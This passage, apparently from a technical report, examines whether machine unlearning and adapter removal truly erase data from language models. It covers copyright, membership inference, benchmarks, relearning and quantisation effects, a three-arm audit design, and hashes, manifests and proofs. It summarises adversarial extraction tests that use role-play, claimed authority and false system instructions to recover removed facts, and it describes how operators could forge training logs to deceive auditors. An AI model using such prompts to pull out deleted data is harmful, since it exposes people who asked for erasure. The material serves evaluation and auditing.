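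Deletion also doesn't cancel liability for past infringement. Suno copied the recordings before and during training, and users generated infringing songs while the model was available, so Suno would still owe damages for that period. In Germany, it could even face an injunction after deletion, because courts there presume that someone who has infringed once may do so again. To overcome that presumption, a company normally has to promise to pay a penalty for any repetition.

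If weights are not a copy, copyright does not require the developer to delete the adapter, and the copyright owner has to rely on stopping infringing outputs. However, separating one owner's works in an adapter could make it harder for the developer to argue that the adapter's weights contain no copies. AdapterSwap's adapters, for example, seem to have nearly memorised many of their training pages. An owner could run the system with and without the adapter to show where reproduced text came from, which is difficult with a single network trained on everything.

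Copyright and exact unlearning also require the removal of different things. Exact unlearning would remove the facts and general style a model learned from a work, but the owner usually has no claim to these because copyright doesn't protect them. Copyright does cover the work wherever it appears. If fans posted the lyrics of "Männer" on a hundred websites, deleting GEMA's licensed copy would not remove the lyrics from the model, even if the result matched the reference model.

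### When a licence runs out

Adapters may be most useful when the training was lawful but the permission was temporary. Suppose a newspaper licenses its archive to a developer for three years, and the developer trains an adapter on it. If the adapter has memorised articles and a court follows the Munich approach, the licence has to cover storing the adapter as well as training it. The developer would then infringe copyright by keeping the adapter after the licence ends, and could end the infringement by deleting it.

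If a court decides that a model's weights don't contain a newspaper's articles, the newspaper can't use copyright to make the developer delete the weights when the licence expires, so it needs a contract that requires deletion. In practice, it also needs one wherever the law is unclear, since neither side would want to fund a test case at the end of every licence.

A developer that has trained one network on all its data can't easily accept a license that requires it to remove an archive when the license ends, because it would have to retrain the model or withdraw it. The developer would probably insist on keeping the trained model permanently and pay for that right. With a removable module like FlexOlmo's, the parties could instead agree on a price for three years' use.

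The contract would need to list what the developer has to delete besides the adapter, including any copies and any models trained on its answers. It would also need to specify what happens if the base model learned from the newspaper's articles on the open web. A fixed term would have little practical effect if the developer had published the adapter.

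## What tests of a model can show about remaining traces

A newspaper whose licence has expired, or a customer who has asked for erasure, can't inspect the developer's servers but may be able to query the model. Researchers can test for traces of particular text in several ways, from asking the model to recite it to retraining the model briefly and measuring how quickly it produces the text again. All of these tests can miss content that is still in the weights, and most can also give a positive result when the model has only guessed well.

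### Asking the model for the text

In an extraction test, the tester gives the model the opening of a document, or a question about it, and counts how often the model produces the rest. If the model returns a long, distinctive passage word for word, its weights almost certainly hold that passage, but it may have learned the passage from a near-copy that nobody deleted. For short matches, the tester needs to compare the results with those of a model that never saw the document. FlexOlmo's developers did this by running their attack on the public model too.

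A failed extraction proves less than a successful one, because another prompt or another attempt might have worked. Many evaluations use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token, so it gives the same answer each time it is asked the same question. Chatbots usually use sampling, which picks each token partly at random. *Leak@k*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, reports that almost all existing unlearning methods leak under ordinary sampling, though many look successful under greedy decoding. If each sampled answer has a 1% chance of containing the removed text, a greedy test will probably miss it, but someone who asks 100 times has a 63% chance of seeing it.

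### Testing whether a text was in the training data

Membership inference can detect a fainter trace, because the model doesn't have to produce the text. The tester calculates a score, such as the average log-probability the model gives to the text's tokens, and counts the text as training data if the score passes a threshold. The true positive rate is the share of training texts the test correctly flags, and the false positive rate is the share of unseen texts it wrongly flags. A looser threshold raises both. The AUC summarises the test's performance across all thresholds in one number, from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect test.

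Early results overstated how well membership tests can detect whether a text was in a model's training data. Many researchers compared texts from before the model's training cutoff with later ones, which can be told apart by topic or vocabulary without consulting the model. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem for OLMo 2, whose training data is public, by matching the training and unseen texts on quality, date and wording as closely as the researchers could. A classifier using only the words then had an AUC of 0.50, which is chance level, while the best of 18 membership tests averaged 0.68. When the researchers deliberately mismatched the texts again, some AUCs changed by as much as 0.42.

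More computing power improves membership inference attacks only a little. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained over 4,000 models to calibrate one of the strongest known attacks. For models trained in the usual way, with one pass over the data, the AUC stayed below 0.7. It was higher when training repeated each text. For a model with 44 million parameters, a second pass over half as much data raised it from 0.620 to 0.744. They also found no correlation between the texts this attack identified and the texts they could extract, so a model that passes one test may still fail the other.

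Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, came closest to ideal conditions. They repeated a late, 50-billion-token stage of OLMo 2 1B's training with the same data in the same order, but inserted one document, chosen by coin flip, from each of 7,814 matched pairs. The original model, which never saw the inserted documents, served as a nearly perfect reference model.

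Even with this reference, the AUC for new documents inserted once was only 0.767. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unseen documents, the test detected 3.8% of the inserted ones. A refined score with a separate threshold for each type of source raised that to 31.4%. If an auditor used the simpler version on 10,000 documents, of which 100 were in the training data, it would correctly flag about 4 and wrongly flag 99. About 96% of the flagged documents would therefore not have been in the training data. RC Trust's *When language models remember too much* reports a talk in which the computer scientist Ivan Habernal described membership inference as evidence but not definitive proof.

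A collection is much easier to test than a single document. Banaei and colleagues needed only 13 matched pairs for an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on a set of documents, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. They needed 14 pairs when the reference model was trained on the same data in a different order, and 87 when it was an earlier checkpoint of the tested model. A newspaper with thousands of articles can therefore test for traces more easily than a customer with one message, provided it has similar articles that the model has never seen.

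Test results depend heavily on the comparison texts. The inserted arXiv papers became more probable than their held-out partners by 0.023 nats per token. But the held-out papers also became more probable than under the original model, by 0.042 nats, because the model had got better at scientific papers in general. A tester who compared the two models without matched papers could easily have mistaken this improvement for memory of the inserted papers.

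Adapters should be easier to test than pretrained models, because developers often train them on the same text several times. When the researchers inserted arXiv papers into the training data repeatedly, the test began to detect most of them somewhere between four and eight exposures, at the same 1% false positive rate. AdapterSwap trained its adapters on their pages ten times.

### What the standard benchmarks measure

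To calculate forget quality on TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, the tester first works out a truth ratio for each question about a forgotten author,

R = (average probability of several wrong answers) / (probability of a correct answer in new words),

with each probability adjusted for the answer's length. A model that knows the answer has a low ratio. The tester then compares the altered model's ratios with the reference model's using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which depends on the widest gap between their cumulative distributions. Forget quality is the resulting p-value.

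A high p-value means only that the test didn't detect a difference. TOFU's smallest task has 40 questions in its forget set, so the two distributions can be 30 percentage points apart at their widest without the p-value falling below the usual 5% threshold. With 400 questions, the limit is just under 10 points. Forget quality also depends on the probabilities of prepared answers to plainly worded questions, so it doesn't measure what the model would write if someone worded the questions differently.

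MUSE, the benchmark of news articles and books, has six criteria. The model should not reproduce the removed text or answer questions about its contents, and membership inference should not reveal that the model was trained on that text. The model should keep its other knowledge, and the removal method should still work when requests are large or arrive one after another.

For membership inference, MUSE compares the altered model's AUC with that of a retrained model, and a difference in either direction counts against the method. This is sensible, because an altered model that assigns a text a much lower probability than ordinary unseen text can suggest to outsiders that the text was removed. Someone who asked for their data to be erased might not want others to learn of the request. In a student project at Stanford, Mou looked for such signs of removal in 258 models altered by four unlearning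 methods, and could identify texts from the forget set with up to 99% accuracy.

### The Microsoft and UMass Amherst study

High forget quality does not guarantee that the removed facts are hard to recover. Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues at Microsoft and the University of Massachusetts Amherst tested this in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026). They summarised the work for a wider audience in Microsoft Research's *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (30 November 2026).

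The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on 20 questions and answers about each of the 200 authors in TOFU. They then tried to remove 2, 10 or 20 authors using six methods. Four of these change the weights: NPO; SimNPO, a simpler version of NPO; AltPO, which also rewards plausible alternative answers; and RMU, which redirects the model's internal signals for the forget set. The other two leave the weights unchanged. SPUL adds a trained prompt, and ICUL adds examples that include a wrong answer.

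| Method | Forget quality, 2 authors | 10 authors | 20 authors | Adversarial tests that leaked, 2 authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 0.965 | 0.942 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 0.924 | 0.984 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 0.988 | 0.994 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 0.466 | 0.581 | 84.3% |
| SPUL | 0.266 | 0.006 | 0.001 | Not tested |
| ICUL | 0.405 | 0.088 | 0.006 | Not tested |
| No unlearning | – | – | – | 87.5% |

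By the standard measure, NPO, SimNPO and AltPO succeeded at every size of request. The four methods that change the weights were also about equally good at preserving the model's other knowledge.

In the adversarial tests, a second language model wrote prompts designed to draw out the removed answers and revised those that failed. The prompts came in eight styles, including role-play, claims of authority, false system instructions and rewordings of the question. Combining 40 questions with the eight styles gave 320 tests per method. A third model scored each response from 0 to 1 for how much of the correct answer it revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a leak. Results varied widely by style. Multiple-choice questions succeeded against AltPO in 45% of cases, while asking RMU's model to complete a partly written text succeeded in 95%.

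Plain questions in seven other languages produced far fewer leaks, 33 in 1,116 attempts, or 2.95%. The researchers measured these leaks differently, by word overlap with the correct answer. The rate was 10% in German and zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. If the correct answers were in English, some of the difference between languages may come from the measure, since a correct reply in Arabic script would share almost no words with them.

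### How much of the leakage was guessing

Gupta and colleagues compared the altered models with one that had forgotten nothing, but they report no attack rate for a model that never learned about the two removed authors. Without that control, it is unclear how much of the 73% to 84% attack rate comes from memory. If a never-trained model scored 10%, at least 63 points would need another explanation, but if it scored 70%, NPO would be less than three points above the rate expected from perfect removal. A suitable model was available, because calculating forget quality requires one.

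The control matters because some answers are easy to guess. The study's main example of a leak is the recovered fact that an author named Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City. Another recovered fact is that he is male. A model with no training data about him might well guess both from his name.

The judge is also unreliable. One of the researchers checked ten responses by hand without seeing the scores, and agreed with the judge on seven. In one disagreement, the model had made up occupations for the author's parents, both wrong, but the judge gave the response 0.739, well above the threshold. The researchers treat the strong correlation between the judge's scores and word overlap (r = 0.924) as support for the judge. It could equally be a weakness, because a false answer that repeats the wording of the question overlaps heavily with the true one.

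Some of the recovered answers can't be guesses. One model named the French literary prize that the invented author had won. Another reproduced almost exactly a long sentence from the training data about how the professions of the second author's parents had shaped his writing. The study therefore shows that content remained despite high forget quality, but not how much. It also covers only one small model and two authors, because the adversarial tests took too much computation to repeat on the larger forget sets.

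### Content that returns with a little training

In a relearning test, the tester briefly trains the altered model on some text and checks whether the removed knowledge comes back. If it returns faster than a model without that knowledge could learn it, the weights probably still held it. But the training can itself teach the model the answers. Feng, Xu and colleagues show in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some evaluations add substantial new information this way, and that results vary a good deal between tasks.

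In *A Robust Unlearning Method with Adaptive Knowledge Guidance and Memory Preservation*, Tian and Zhou used a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, on which the original model answered about 65% of questions correctly. After unlearning with RMU and then training on ten examples from the forget set, the model scored 48%. A model unlearned by another method scored 55%. Such a small number of examples suggests that the knowledge was still easy to recover, although the model may have relearned some of it from the examples themselves.

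Deeb and Roger's 2024 stress test, which *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM* discusses, largely avoids this problem. It uses independent facts, such as the birthdays of invented people. The tester makes the model unlearn all of them, retrains it on some, and asks about the rest. Since knowing one person's birthday doesn't help the model guess another's, any improvement on the rest must come from information still in the weights. Retraining recovered 88% of the accuracy the models had before unlearning.

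The post also describes a useful check on the test itself, in which the researchers taught the model facts by training one set of layers and then tried to remove them by changing only other layers. The facts had to still be in the layers that learned them, and the test recovered them. According to the paper's summary on the website of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, tests on facts learned through fine-tuning may make unlearning look more robust than it is for facts learned in pretraining. TOFU uses fine-tuning to teach models about its fictional authors, so its results may overstate robustness in this way.

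Customers often fine-tune a model for their own purposes, which can accidentally reverse unlearning. To measure this, Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) built BLUR, a benchmark that includes retraining texts of varying relevance, none of which contains the answers. The scores below show how much a model's answers about the removed subject overlap with the original model's.

| Removed subject and method | After unlearning | After closely related text | After less related text | After meaningless Latin |
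|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter, gradient ascent | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Harry Potter, NPO | 0.28 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Famous people, gradient ascent | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| Famous people, NPO | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.10 |

For Harry Potter, the closer the retraining text was to the removed subject, the more came back. For the famous people, text about car brands worked about as well as text about films and celebrities. Text about car brands is unlikely to have restored biographical facts. Training on any normal English probably helped the damaged model write normal answers again, and those share more words with the originals. Retraining a model that never knew the subjects on the same texts would show how much of the increase came from this effect.

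### Content that returns with compression

Developers often shrink a model by quantisation, which stores each weight less precisely so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. *Reversing unlearning with compression techniques*, a post on the LessWrong forum, describes a 2024 finding that 4-bit quantisation restores a substantial part of the knowledge that unlearning had supposedly removed. The post also reports a replication of the result on the TOFU benchmark with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A developer could therefore find no trace of the removed data when testing the full model, then release a compressed version that reveals some of it.

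A likely reason is that unlearning methods change each weight only slightly, to avoid damaging other knowledge. A 4-bit format has only 16 values for each group of weights. Suppose two neighbouring values are 0.027 and 0.037. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.0300 to 0.0305, rounding undoes the change because both numbers round to 0.027. A tester should therefore examine the exact version that users will run.

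### Examining the model's internal signals

A probe is a small classifier trained to read information from a model's internal signals, such as whether a person named in the question is a novelist. If the probe succeeds where the model refuses to answer, the model may still contain the information. But the probe can also learn the answer from its own training examples or from a clue in the question. Like the other tests, it therefore needs a control, which here is a probe trained in the same way on a model that never saw the data.

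Other researchers change the internal signals and observe what the model does. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* describes removing one direction from the internal signals of several unlearned models to test whether this restored their scores on the forgotten subject. It did for some unlearning methods, and removing random directions had no significant effect, which makes the result more convincing. Recovery was not confirmed for two other methods, but this is weaker evidence because the information might lie in a direction nobody tried.

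Researchers can overstate what such measurements show. In *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures*, Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026) measured how much probability a model gave to a removed person's name early in its answer. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters never named the person in their tests, but it scored 3.06 on this measure, so they classed the result as hiding rather than erasure. An 8-billion-parameter version scored 0.066, which they classed as "true erasure". However, their method trains a LoRA adapter to suppress the subject, so the subject can return if someone detaches the adapter, whatever the score.

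Changing the form of a question can reveal as much as a probe. Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, trained small models on invented biographies and then unlearned the answers to questions about them. Accuracy on the questions fell below 20%. When given the start of a biography to continue, however, the models still supplied many of the facts, especially for people whose biographies had appeared ten times as often. A model trained to reply "I don't know" could still complete over 98% of the biographies. The gap between answering and completing was wider in larger models.

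### When forgotten and retained material overlap

Most benchmarks keep the questions a model should fail clearly separate from those it should answer, but real requests can mix the two. BLUR therefore also combines both kinds in one prompt, such as a question about Harry Potter followed by one about a different fantasy series. After gradient ascent, the overlap between the model's answer to the second question and the original model's answer was 0.31 when that question was asked alone and 0.14 when it followed the Harry Potter question. With NPO, the overlap fell from 0.30 to 0.15. Hu and colleagues give no matching figures for the original model, so some of the drop may come from asking two questions at once.

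A retrained model shouldn't do particularly badly on the second question, so a large drop is a trace of the unlearning method, even if it isn't a trace of the removed text. Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Hidden Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, report a similar side effect, in which models lose harmless knowledge that standard benchmarks don't cover.

### What carries over to a detached adapter

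Most of these failures come from altering weights that had already learned the content. Brief training or rounding can restore the content because the weights still contain it. If an operator detaches an unmerged adapter from a base model that never saw the data, the remaining weights contain none of it. The base would learn from related text no faster than before, and quantising it would not restore anything. Detachment also leaves none of the marks that Mou used to identify forgotten texts, because the operator hasn't trained the base away from those texts.

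The failures still matter if the base model was also trained on the text, if the adapter only suppresses content, or if the operator merged the adapter and later altered the merged weights to hide what the adapter had added.

Many of these studies are weakened by the lack of a control model that was never trained on the removed data, since retraining a large model just for comparison is rarely practical. Detaching an adapter also solves this problem. The operator already has the untouched base model, which serves as the control if its own training did not include that data.

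### A test with three arms

A good test of adapter removal would put the same prompts to three versions of the system:

- **Adapter on:** the system as it was before the request. This arm shows whether the prompts can detect the content at all.
- **Adapter removed:** the live service after removal, including its router, its other adapters and any cached files.
- **Never trained:** a system in which no component learned from the data. This arm shows how often the model would produce the same answers by guessing or from other sources.

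If the base is clean and only the one adapter learned from the data, the last two arms should have identical weights. A difference between them beyond random variation would suggest a fault in the service, such as a server that still uses a merged copy.

If the operator isn't sure whether the base model saw the removed text in training, it can't use that model as the control that never trained on the text. If it did, the tested model and the control would both have learned the text and would score alike, so the tested model's remaining knowledge would look like guessing. The divergence check in the Separable Expert Architecture has this flaw, and its published results also lack a test with the adapter on. The operator needs a different control, either a model that finished training before the text existed or one whose training data it has searched without finding the text.

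A different model will find some texts easier for reasons that have nothing to do with the removed data. Matched documents correct for this, as in Banaei and colleagues' experiment. Before training the adapter, the operator pairs similar documents and flips a coin to decide which of each pair to leave out. Let F be the documents that went in, H the ones held out, and L the average log-probability per token. The trace is then

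T = [L_removed(F) − L_removed(H)] − [L_never(F) − L_never(H)].

If the system after removal gives −2.10 for F and −2.15 for H, and the never-trained one gives −2.30 and −2.32, then T = 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.03 nats per token. With enough pairs to rule out chance, a positive value suggests that some part of the service still retains information from F. The held-out documents must be new to both models, which is easier to ensure for a company's support messages than for a newspaper's published articles.

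The operator can also plant a random eight-digit number in several of the adapter's training records. A model never trained on those records would produce the number by chance once in 100 million attempts, so this part of the test hardly needs a control. But it can only detect what survives from the adapter's own training, not whether the base model learned the real documents from somewhere else.

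The pattern across all three arms determines what the operator can conclude.

| Adapter on | Adapter removed | Never trained | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many leaks | Few | Few | These prompts detect no remaining trace |
| Many leaks | Many | Few | The content survives in the base, the router, another adapter or a cached copy |
| Many leaks | Many | Many | The answers are easy to guess or come from other sources, so the tester needs more distinctive ones |
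| Few leaks | Few | Few | The prompts are too weak to show anything |

The last row is easy to overlook. A tester who ran only the middle arm would see few leaks and might report that the deletion succeeded, even though the same prompts had found almost nothing while the adapter was still attached.

The operator has to run the test before finishing the deletion, because it requires both the adapter and the person's text. The operator can run all three arms, unloading the adapter for the second, and then erase the adapter, the prompts and any answers that contain the text. A later check for cached copies would have to use the planted number, which isn't anyone's personal data.

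### What no leaks in 1,000 prompts means

Suppose the adapter-removed arm produces no leaks at all in 1,000 independent prompts. The true rate could still be above zero. If each prompt has a probability p of causing a leak, the chance of seeing none in n prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

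If a model leaks nothing on 1,000 test prompts, the 95% upper confidence limit on its leak rate is about 0.3%. A service that received 100,000 similar questions a day could leak up to 300 times a day without contradicting the test. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about 3 million prompts with no leaks.

A comparison between a system after removal and one never trained on the data has a similar margin of error. If the first leaks 4 times in 1,000 prompts and the second 3 times, the difference is 0.1 percentage points, give or take about 0.5. These counts are compatible with complete removal, but also with about one extra leak in every 200 prompts.

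The calculation assumes that the prompts are independent, but in many test sets they aren't. If a tester writes 25 versions of each of 40 questions, all 25 may fail for the same reason. In the worst case, the 1,000 prompts carry no more information than 40, and the limit rises from 0.3% to about 7%.

The limit also applies only to the kinds of prompts tested. In Gupta and colleagues' study, four altered models leaked on 73% to 84% of adversarial questions in English, though some of those leaks may have been guesses. The same models leaked on about 3% of plain questions in other languages, and on none of those in Arabic, Hindi or Japanese.

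## What training records can prove that tests cannot

A model can pass any number of tests and still retain something from a deleted document. Examining the weights or checking the operator's log of the training run is not enough to rule this out either, because an operator can often find other data that would have produced almost the same weights.

### How to forge a training log

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical operator who trained a model on an example x* and must now remove that example. Instead of retraining, the operator wants to convince an auditor that the existing model never used x*.

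The auditor asks for a log of the training run, containing the checkpoints and the batch of examples used at each step. To check a step, the auditor loads the checkpoint before it, trains on the listed batch, and measures the distance between the result and the next checkpoint in the log. Different machines give slightly different results, so the auditor accepts any distance below a small threshold ε.

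The operator leaves the checkpoints alone and changes the batches:

1. Find every step whose batch contained x*.
2. For each of these steps, draw a pool of examples at random from the rest of the data.
3. Assemble many candidate batches from the pool.
4. Compute where each candidate would have moved the weights from the recorded checkpoint.
5. Put the candidate that lands closest to the next checkpoint into the log, in place of the real batch.

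If every distance is below ε, the log passes without mentioning x*, and the weights have not changed at all.

This works because a training step depends only on the average of the updates from the examples in the batch. Let μ be the average update over all the data, σ² the variance of one example's update, and b the batch size. The probability that a random batch's update g lies at least ε from μ is

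P(‖g − μ‖ ≥ ε) ≤ σ²/(bε²).

With σ = 0.01, ε = 0.001 and batches of 1,000, at least 90% of batches fall within ε of μ, and any two of those are within 2ε of each other. Thudi and colleagues forged training steps for a small handwritten-digit classifier with errors of about 10⁻⁶, using batches of 1,000. Errors stayed below 10⁻⁴ even when all the replacements came from a sixtieth of the data.

Some definitions of approximate unlearning require only that the weights be close to those of a model trained without the data. If a forged log exists, the original weights already meet that definition, so the operator can comply without changing them. Thudi and colleagues conclude that an auditor can verify only which procedure the operator followed.

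Their general proof assumes that the replacement data come from the same distribution as the original data, that the operator can choose the batch size and keep drawing examples, and that the auditor tolerates some error. The first assumption is doubtful for distinctive text, since no other customer's message teaches a model the same account number. A forger would then have to rely on a large batch to hide the difference. That could work, because the auditor restarts from a recorded checkpoint at every step, so small errors never add up. An extraction test might still show that the model had learned a document missing from its log, but nothing in the weights can prove that it had not learned one.

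### Whether an auditor can detect the forgery

Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, compared forging errors with the ordinary differences between repeated runs. At 32-bit precision on the same type of hardware, the ordinary differences were at most about 10⁻⁶. Forging a whole batch produced errors at least 10,000 times larger than those differences, so an auditor could detect the forgery with a carefully chosen error threshold. With deterministic settings and the original hardware, repeated runs matched exactly, so the auditor could require zero error.

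These results are less reassuring for language models. The largest network in the study had only 5.7 million parameters. Forging errors came closest to ordinary noise, and were sometimes no larger, when the operator replaced one example in a batch of 100 and trained in bfloat16, a format many language-model developers use. When the researchers repeated the training from an honest log on a different type of GPU, the results differed by up to 10⁻⁶, so an auditor who expected differences of at most 10⁻⁸ would reject the log.

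*The Measure of Deception* (Dixit, Hui and Saab, 2025) argues from theory that forgeries are rare. The volume of data points that could imitate a given update to within a tolerance ε is at most proportional to ε^((d−r)/2), where d is the number of dimensions in the data and r depends on the model. If d − r is 20, halving ε reduces this bound about a thousandfold. A forger would therefore need unusual data, which statistical tests might reveal. But the theory concerns random draws, so it doesn't rule out forgery by someone who already holds a near-copy of the deleted document.

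A dishonest operator can also retrain without the deleted data but choose batches that resemble the original ones. *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested this on image classifiers, replacing each deleted image in the original batches with the most similar remaining image of the same class. The training log passes verification with zero error because the operator really performed every step it records. The retrained model also passed a test in which data owners plant mislabelled images, request their deletion, and check whether the model still makes the planted mistake.

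The second method edits the old log, which is much faster than retraining. The table gives each model's F1 score, out of 100, for classifying the deleted images.

| Model | Handwritten digits | Everyday objects | House numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.5 | 100 | 100 |
| Honest retraining | 96.4 | 83.6 | 94.3 |
| Retraining with similar images | 96.3 | 82.4 | 94.6 |
| Edited log | 99.3 | 100 | 100 |

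The operator who passed both checks kept almost nothing measurable from the deleted images. A variant that searched for batches with similar updates kept more on the digits, at 98.2, but only matched honest retraining on the other two sets. The edited log did preserve what the model had learned, but the planted images exposed it almost every time, and its errors of up to about 10⁻³ were far above ordinary 32-bit noise. The paper proves that a log can pass even when the operator chose the batches dishonestly, but it gives much weaker evidence that such an operator can keep the benefit of the deleted data.

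Taking the choice of batches away from the operator would prevent most of this. *zkUnlearner* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proposes choosing them with a verifiable random function, which produces random numbers with a proof that nobody manipulated them. This doesn't help if the remaining data contains a duplicate of the deleted example, since any batch with the duplicate teaches the model the same thing. The paper therefore also proposes making the operator prove how similar each remaining example's update is to the deleted example's, and flagging close matches.

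*Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) instead has the developer add a signal to the altered model that separates forgotten from retained text. An auditor with access to the model's internals can measure the signal, while a second component hides it from ordinary users. This could help an honest developer document its work, but a dishonest one could presumably train the signal into the model without removing anything.

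### Hashes, manifests and logs

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file, typically 32 bytes. Changing one bit of the file changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. If the base model's hash is the same before and after an adapter's training, the base did not change. Comparing hashes would also expose an operator who had merged the adapter into the base and then subtracted it, because rounding errors would leave the weights slightly different. Abdullah X published hashes for models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, and the method has no practical size limit, since larger files only take longer to read.

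A hash of the base model can help show what the model learned if the hash is dated. Suppose an operator gives an outsider the hash on 1 March, and a customer writes her first message on 2 March. Weights with that hash cannot have learned from her messages. The auditor doesn't need the training log to establish this, so it doesn't matter whether the log was forged. Publishing an open-weight model also supplies such a date. The argument doesn't work for a newspaper archive older than the model, or for earlier text that the customer later repeated.

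For older material, the auditor needs a manifest, a signed list of the data used to train each component. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) describes one that also covers sources, licences and preprocessing. It uses a Merkle tree, which is built by hashing each document, then hashing the results in pairs until one root hash remains. The operator publishes the root and can later prove that a document is on the list without showing the other documents. For a list of a million documents, the proof requires revealing about 20 hashes.

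An operator can also prove that a document is absent from the list, for example by sorting the entries and revealing the two it would fall between. In *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (2022), each person who requests deletion receives a proof of absence, and the operator must show that the set of deleted records only ever grows, so no deleted record can return. But a proof of absence does not rule out near-copies, because changing one comma changes the hash. The signature shows only who issued the list, so an operator could still train on a document and leave it off.

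A deletion log records what the operator erased and when. If each entry includes the hash of the previous one, nobody can alter an old entry without changing all the later hashes. This protects the log only if an outsider already holds a recent hash, because an operator who rewrites the whole log can recompute every hash. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of verification methods, assumes that a dishonest provider can do this. The hashes also don't prevent the operator from writing a false entry in the first place.

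### Proofs of computation and trusted hardware

A zero-knowledge proof lets an operator prove that it performed a calculation correctly on data and weights it has committed to, without revealing either. Such a proof can show that a model came from running a stated algorithm on the listed documents. This rules out secret additions to that run, but it does not rule out a second run that the operator never disclosed.

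Such proofs take a lot of computation. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier systems that prove full training steps. The largest model among them was an image classifier with 10.1 million parameters. Each step took 882 seconds to prove, so a thousand steps would take about ten days.

Proofs for adapters have reached much larger models. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove the forward pass, backward pass and parameter updates of LoRA training in *zkLoRA*, which they tested on Llama models with up to 13 billion parameters. Akgül and colleagues report that proving each LoRA step on 2,048 tokens takes 16.8 to 31.2 seconds. At that rate, proving the training of a typical AdapterSwap adapter, with ten passes over 50 million tokens, would take 47 to 88 days if the steps ran one after another. These figures may be optimistic, since Liang and colleagues needed 41 to 59 seconds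 to prove a forward pass alone, on 512 tokens and models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters.

Their own system avoids the training run. The operator commits to the model's weights, the auditor then chooses some text, and the operator proves what loss the model assigns to it. A newspaper could use this to run a membership test without seeing the weights, and the operator could not adjust the model to suit the chosen text. They estimate 131 seconds per proof at 13 billion parameters, by adding up timings for the main operations. This is still a test, so it has all the limits of membership inference.

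Trusted hardware is an alternative to proving each calculation. A processor with a secure enclave runs a program in protected memory and signs a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the program. Zhang and colleagues describe an earlier proof of unlearning that uses Intel's version, SGX. The auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer and assume that nobody has broken the enclave. The program runs normally, so model size is limited by protected memory and speed rather than by proof length. Akgül and colleagues caution that an enclave alone cannot prove which data an operator used, because it trains on whatever batches the operator supplies.

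| Evidence | What it establishes | Whom the auditor must trust | Largest model shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of the base | The file has not changed | Whoever recorded the earlier hash | 2.8 billion parameters, with no practical limit |
| Signed manifest | Which data the operator declared | The operator, for completeness | Does not depend on model size |
| Deletion log | What the operator reported erasing, and when | The operator, and an outsider who holds a recent hash | Does not depend on model size |
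| Proof of full training | The model came from the listed data | The operator, about any other runs | 10.1 million |
| Proof of LoRA training | The adapter came from the listed data | The operator, about any other runs | 13 billion |
| Proof of a test score | The model's loss on the auditor's text | Nobody, beyond the cryptography | 13 billion, from timings of the main operations |
| Hardware attestation | Which program ran | The chip's manufacturer | Depends on protected memory |

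### An audit of one deletion

Suppose a service uses the Separable Expert Architecture with Llama-3.1-8B, which Meta released in July 2024. A user joins in March 2026 and asks for deletion in December. The user's directory contains a personal adapter, steering vectors and a routing bias. An auditor would need these documents, in this order:

| Document | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| 1. The request, with an index linking the account to stored data | These are the messages and files that the request covers |
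| 2. Meta's published hash and the hash of the operator's copy | The base has not changed since 2024, so it learned nothing from the user's messages |
| 3. Hashes of the shared adapters and router, lodged with an outsider before March 2026 | The other shared parts learned nothing from them either |
| 4. Manifests for every adapter trained since March 2026 | The messages trained only the files in the user's directory |
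| 5. Service logs showing which files the system loaded or merged | These are the cached copies that the operator must also erase |
| 6. Test results with the directory loaded and unloaded | The service can run without the directory, and the test can tell the difference |
| 7. A signed record listing the hash of each erased file, including backups | The operator reports having erased every copy it knows of |
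| 8. New hashes of the shared parts, taken after deletion | The remaining components are the ones that existed before the user joined |

The system loads its base model in a compressed 4-bit form, so the model's hash won't match Meta's. If the compression is deterministic, the auditor can repeat it on Meta's file and compare the results.

Documents 2, 3 and 8 matter most because together they show that the shared parts cannot contain anything learned from the user's messages, even if the operator lied about the training. The other documents depend more on the operator's honesty. The log that Schneider and colleagues propose covers only parts of documents 6 and 7.

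For document 6, Gulati and Wunder recommend checking a test against exact retraining before relying on it, and measuring how much routine updates change the results. The operator does this work when validating the test, not for each request.

If the operator updated a shared adapter in June 2026 using customers' conversations, document 3 would no longer cover that adapter. The auditor would need a manifest for the update and evidence that the operator trained only on the data listed there, such as a proof of LoRA training.

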